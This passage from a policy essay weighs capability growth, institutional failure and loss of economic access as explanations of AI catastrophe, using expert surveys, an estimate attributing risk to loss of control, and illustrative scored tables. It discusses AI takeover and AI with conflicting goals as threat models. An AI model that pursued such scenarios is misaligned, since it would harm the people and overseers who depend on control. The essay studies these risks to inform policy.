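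Both camps thought AI might master most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029, although *AI 2027* only barely agreed. This second forecast looks too cautious, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. But both camps made this mistake, so it doesn't favour either.

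### Results that would count against each view

The first five questions do separate the explanations, and each suggests something to measure.

| Question and indicator | Against capability growth | Against institutional | Against access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When: harm per million uses, year by year | No rise after new dangerous abilities | No rise after oversight weakens | No rise after wages collapse |
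| Where: site of the first serious harms | Mostly older, weaker systems | The best-audited developers as often as the worst | Places with generous benefits as often as places with none |
| Who: victims' wealth and legal protection | Rich, well-protected people nearly always escape | People who can sue or vote suffer as much as people who can't | Owners suffer as much as workers |
| Warning: records from the year before each disaster | Tests had shown no new ability | Nobody had ignored a complaint or near miss | Victims' incomes and rights had held steady |
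| Equal systems: harm under weak rules ÷ harm under strong rules | Stays far above 1 as systems improve | Falls to about 1 | Countries that share income and power do no better |

The ratio in the last row is the most direct test. In the opening table of invented scores, it is 5 for weak systems (5 ÷ 1) and 20 for highly capable ones (100 ÷ 5). If the capability-growth explanation is right and highly capable systems score 95 even under sound institutions, the ratio is still 5 for weak systems but only about 1.05 for highly capable ones (100 ÷ 95).

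Evidence from weak systems therefore can't show which explanation is right. Michigan reversed nearly twice as large a share of its fraud findings when the computer had acted alone, which is consistent with both explanations. Their predictions differ on whether that ratio will fall towards 1 as systems improve. Researchers shouldn't wait for real disasters to find out. They could put the same model behind different safeguards in an isolated test, and repeat the test with each new model.

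How reassuring a lack of small disasters is also depends on the explanation. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. If Ord is right, ten years without small disasters would offer little reassurance. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, smaller disruptions come first, so those ten years would be reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if somebody builds and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. In 2025 three forecasters from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. If those dates pass without it, the forecasters will have been wrong about the timing, but not necessarily about the danger.

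### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

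For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Without new measures, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent. With practical measures, five remained above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

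| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

The trade publication PPC Land (2026) is the source of the first figure for environmental harm and the second for false information. Inequality and unemployment was the fifth risk to stay above 10 per cent, at 11 per cent.

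These percentages look less extraordinary given the study's threshold for a catastrophe, which was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to judge severity by whichever kind of harm reached the highest level. Sixteen thefts the size of the one at Binance would therefore qualify, even if nobody died.

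The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they always happened together, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and think the risks are probably correlated.

The two highest figures concern what AI can do or help people do, which seems to favour the capability-growth explanation, but the societal risks are close behind. The 95 per cent interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, which includes the estimate for dangerous capabilities. On the five-point severity scale, the two risks scored 3.47 and 3.49. When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, slightly more chose power centralisation (23.5 per cent) than dangerous capabilities (21.6 per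 cent).

The categories don't separate causes well either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from criminals, from AI with the wrong goals and from ordinary failures, so someone who accepts the institutional explanation could also rate it highly.

The effect of practical measures is more informative. The experts expected them to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. In their comments, they blamed much of the remaining risk on economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Safeguards on AI models can't do much about either. But the experts may have had different measures in mind, and the study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

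### How far to trust the numbers

Who answers a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate, before the event, of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Some Delphi experts nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so its high ranking depends on the ratings of very few people.

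Vasco Grilo raised a different problem in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), which announced the study. Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of AI alone. If not, AI might have become associated with the risks because people used it everywhere, without increasing them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) helps to answer this because it covers both AI and all causes. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely it was that more than 10 per cent of the world's population would die within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. So these experts do think AI adds danger, although some who attributed a large share of the risk to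 AI argued that it was becoming part of every path to catastrophe.

The institute also compared a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, with one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
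| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by at least five, while practical measures reduced the Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities by less than half. This does not show that capability matters more, because the step from an assistant to a machine that outdoes everyone is enormous, while "practical" measures are modest by definition. As in Lewontin's analysis, a factor looks more important when it varies more. The forecasters also agreed that rapid progress is dangerous partly because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is an interaction between the two causes.

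The institute's experts were less alarmed than the Delphi panel about the next few years. They gave no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2031. That estimate covers every kind of AI risk, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Part of the gap may exist because the Delphi study included harm to democracy, privacy and other things that are hard to count.

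Experts' forecasts can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. Recent growth in METR's 50 per cent time horizon suggests that AI will reach that level well before then.

Institutions may also move faster than experts expect. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government restricted Anthropic's best models. This did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

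### An even split

Unlike these surveys, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from May 2023, estimates how much of the danger comes from losing control of AI. It puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 11.7 per cent if somebody develops artificial general intelligence by 2070. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points of this, and other AI catastrophes for 6.0.

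The calculation starts with public forecasts on the website Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives about 17 per cent. The essay divides that by a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. This step assumes that AI can't cause such a catastrophe otherwise, so 26 per cent is probably too high even if the forecasts are right.

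The essay then guesses how often catastrophes would involve fierce competition, sudden progress, one dominant AI system or several, and AI with the wrong goals. From these guesses, it concludes that loss of control would cause 35 per cent of AI catastrophes, but that people would be less likely to recover from them:

- Loss of control: 26% × 35% × 63% unrecoverable = 5.7%
- Other causes: 26% × 65% × 35% unrecoverable = 6.0%

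The even split depends on the assumption that loss of control causes 35 per cent of AI catastrophes. If it caused half, the results would be about 8.2 and 4.6 per cent. A reader also objected that an AI-designed pandemic might not differ much from the pandemics that existing defences are meant to stop.

An even split also would not mean that capability and institutions matter equally. The "other" half includes people using AI to make biological weapons, which the capability-growth explanation also covers. The loss-of-control half includes economies of competing AI companies that nobody can steer, which fit the institutional explanation. The estimate is better evidence against worrying only about AI takeover than against any of the three explanations.

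### What each explanation recommends

If very capable AI would be dangerous even under good institutions, the obvious policy is to stop anyone from building it until people know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe systems. The two countries don't trust each other, so the plan depends heavily on checking that everyone complies.

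Alignment research belongs here too, because a pause is useful only if somebody solves alignment during it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that alignment is unsolved and worth funding. They disagree about whether other controls would be enough without alignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they would not.

The institutional explanation supports liability, inspection and independent regulators, because the people who make the decisions don't bear most of the harm. The Delphi experts rated users and the general public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to developers and governments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that competition makes voluntary action inadequate.

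Liability can correct this for ordinary harm, but not for catastrophes. Suppose a company saves 30 by skipping a safety test, which creates a 1 per cent chance of doing 10,000 worth of damage to other people. The expected damage is 100, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the test. But a company that owns only 1,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 10 and it would still skip the test. This is a reason to require insurance, or to have an independent inspector check the system before release. An insurer able to cover the damage would have its own reason to insist on the test.

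If the access explanation is right, people would need transfers or a share in the ownership of AI to replace lost wages. Whoever pays this money could stop, so people would also need courts, elections and competition laws strong enough to constrain the owners of AI, and armies and police forces that one person can't control through machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought this protection might fail, and gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

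### Measures that help under all three, and measures that conflict

Some policies make sense whichever explanation is right. An independent audit of a company's best model can reveal a dangerous ability, a missing safeguard, or a small group with sole use of the system. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor jointly support such audits, along with public safety reports, better protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not have independent control of critical systems, and that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. CFG, a European think tank, similarly identified twenty policies that perform well in five futures, ranging from a US-China arms race to international cooperation.

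Other policies reduce one danger and increase another. Bostrom's argument about dangerous knowledge is a reason to let as few people as possible use the most capable models. But those people would have sole use of models that could help them seize power. A partial solution is to let the public use a model through a service that blocks dangerous requests, while several independent bodies inspect the company that runs the service. The company would still have the unrestricted version, so the inspectors would need the authority to find out who was using it and for what.

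An international halt has a similar problem. Somebody would need the power to inspect the world's largest computing centres and shut them down. Under the institutional explanation, that power would be dangerous unless its holders had to publish their rules and answer to courts.

Strict liability and expensive inspections could drive out small developers and leave a few large companies in control, which is itself a danger according to the access explanation. Sharing the income from AI could also make limits on capability harder to impose. If everyone received a monthly payment out of AI profits, voters and governments would have a reason to oppose any pause that reduced it. Keeping the payment the same during a pause would weaken that reason, but the money would have to come from somewhere else.

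### The cost of acting on the wrong explanation

The invented scores from the opening table show how much harm a mistake might cause. Each row below starts with highly capable AI and failed institutions, where the harm is 100.

| What is true | Limit capability only | Repair institutions only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes are needed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Capability growth mainly drives harm | 5 | 95 | 1 |
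| Institutional failure mainly drives harm | 95 | 5 | 1 |

If both causes are needed, either policy works, so the argument about which matters more has little practical importance. In the other two rows, choosing the wrong policy leaves the harm at 95 instead of 5.

Suppose the truth is one of those two rows, and let p be the probability that capability growth is the main driver. The expected harm is then:

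- Limit capability only: 5p + 95(1 − p) = 95 − 90p
- Repair institutions only: 95p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 90p

Someone who is 70 per cent sure that capability is the main driver would expect harm of 32 from limiting capability alone, 68 from repairing institutions alone, and 1 from doing both. Adding the institutional repairs to the capability limits would therefore be worthwhile if they cost less than 31. Even at 90 per cent confidence, they would be worth adding at any cost below 13. Relying on one explanation therefore makes sense only if a person is very confident in it or the second policy is very expensive.

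The scores leave out the benefits that people would lose by limiting AI, such as new medicines. They are also based on the assumptions that both policies work perfectly, that they don't interfere with each other, and that all mistakes are equally easy to correct. In Bengal, officials who wrongly blamed hoarding delayed their requests for grain by months, but they could still change their minds. A government could also lift an unnecessary limit on AI, although that wouldn't help people who had already died waiting for a cure. Nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control, which is a reason to give some extra weight to limits on capability, provided that the people who enforce them can't keep the power for themselves.

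The scores are not evidence for or against the access explanation, and a government could carry out both policies in the table and still overlook it. AI that is safe, obedient and kept below the level at which anyone could lose control of it might still be able to do most paid work.
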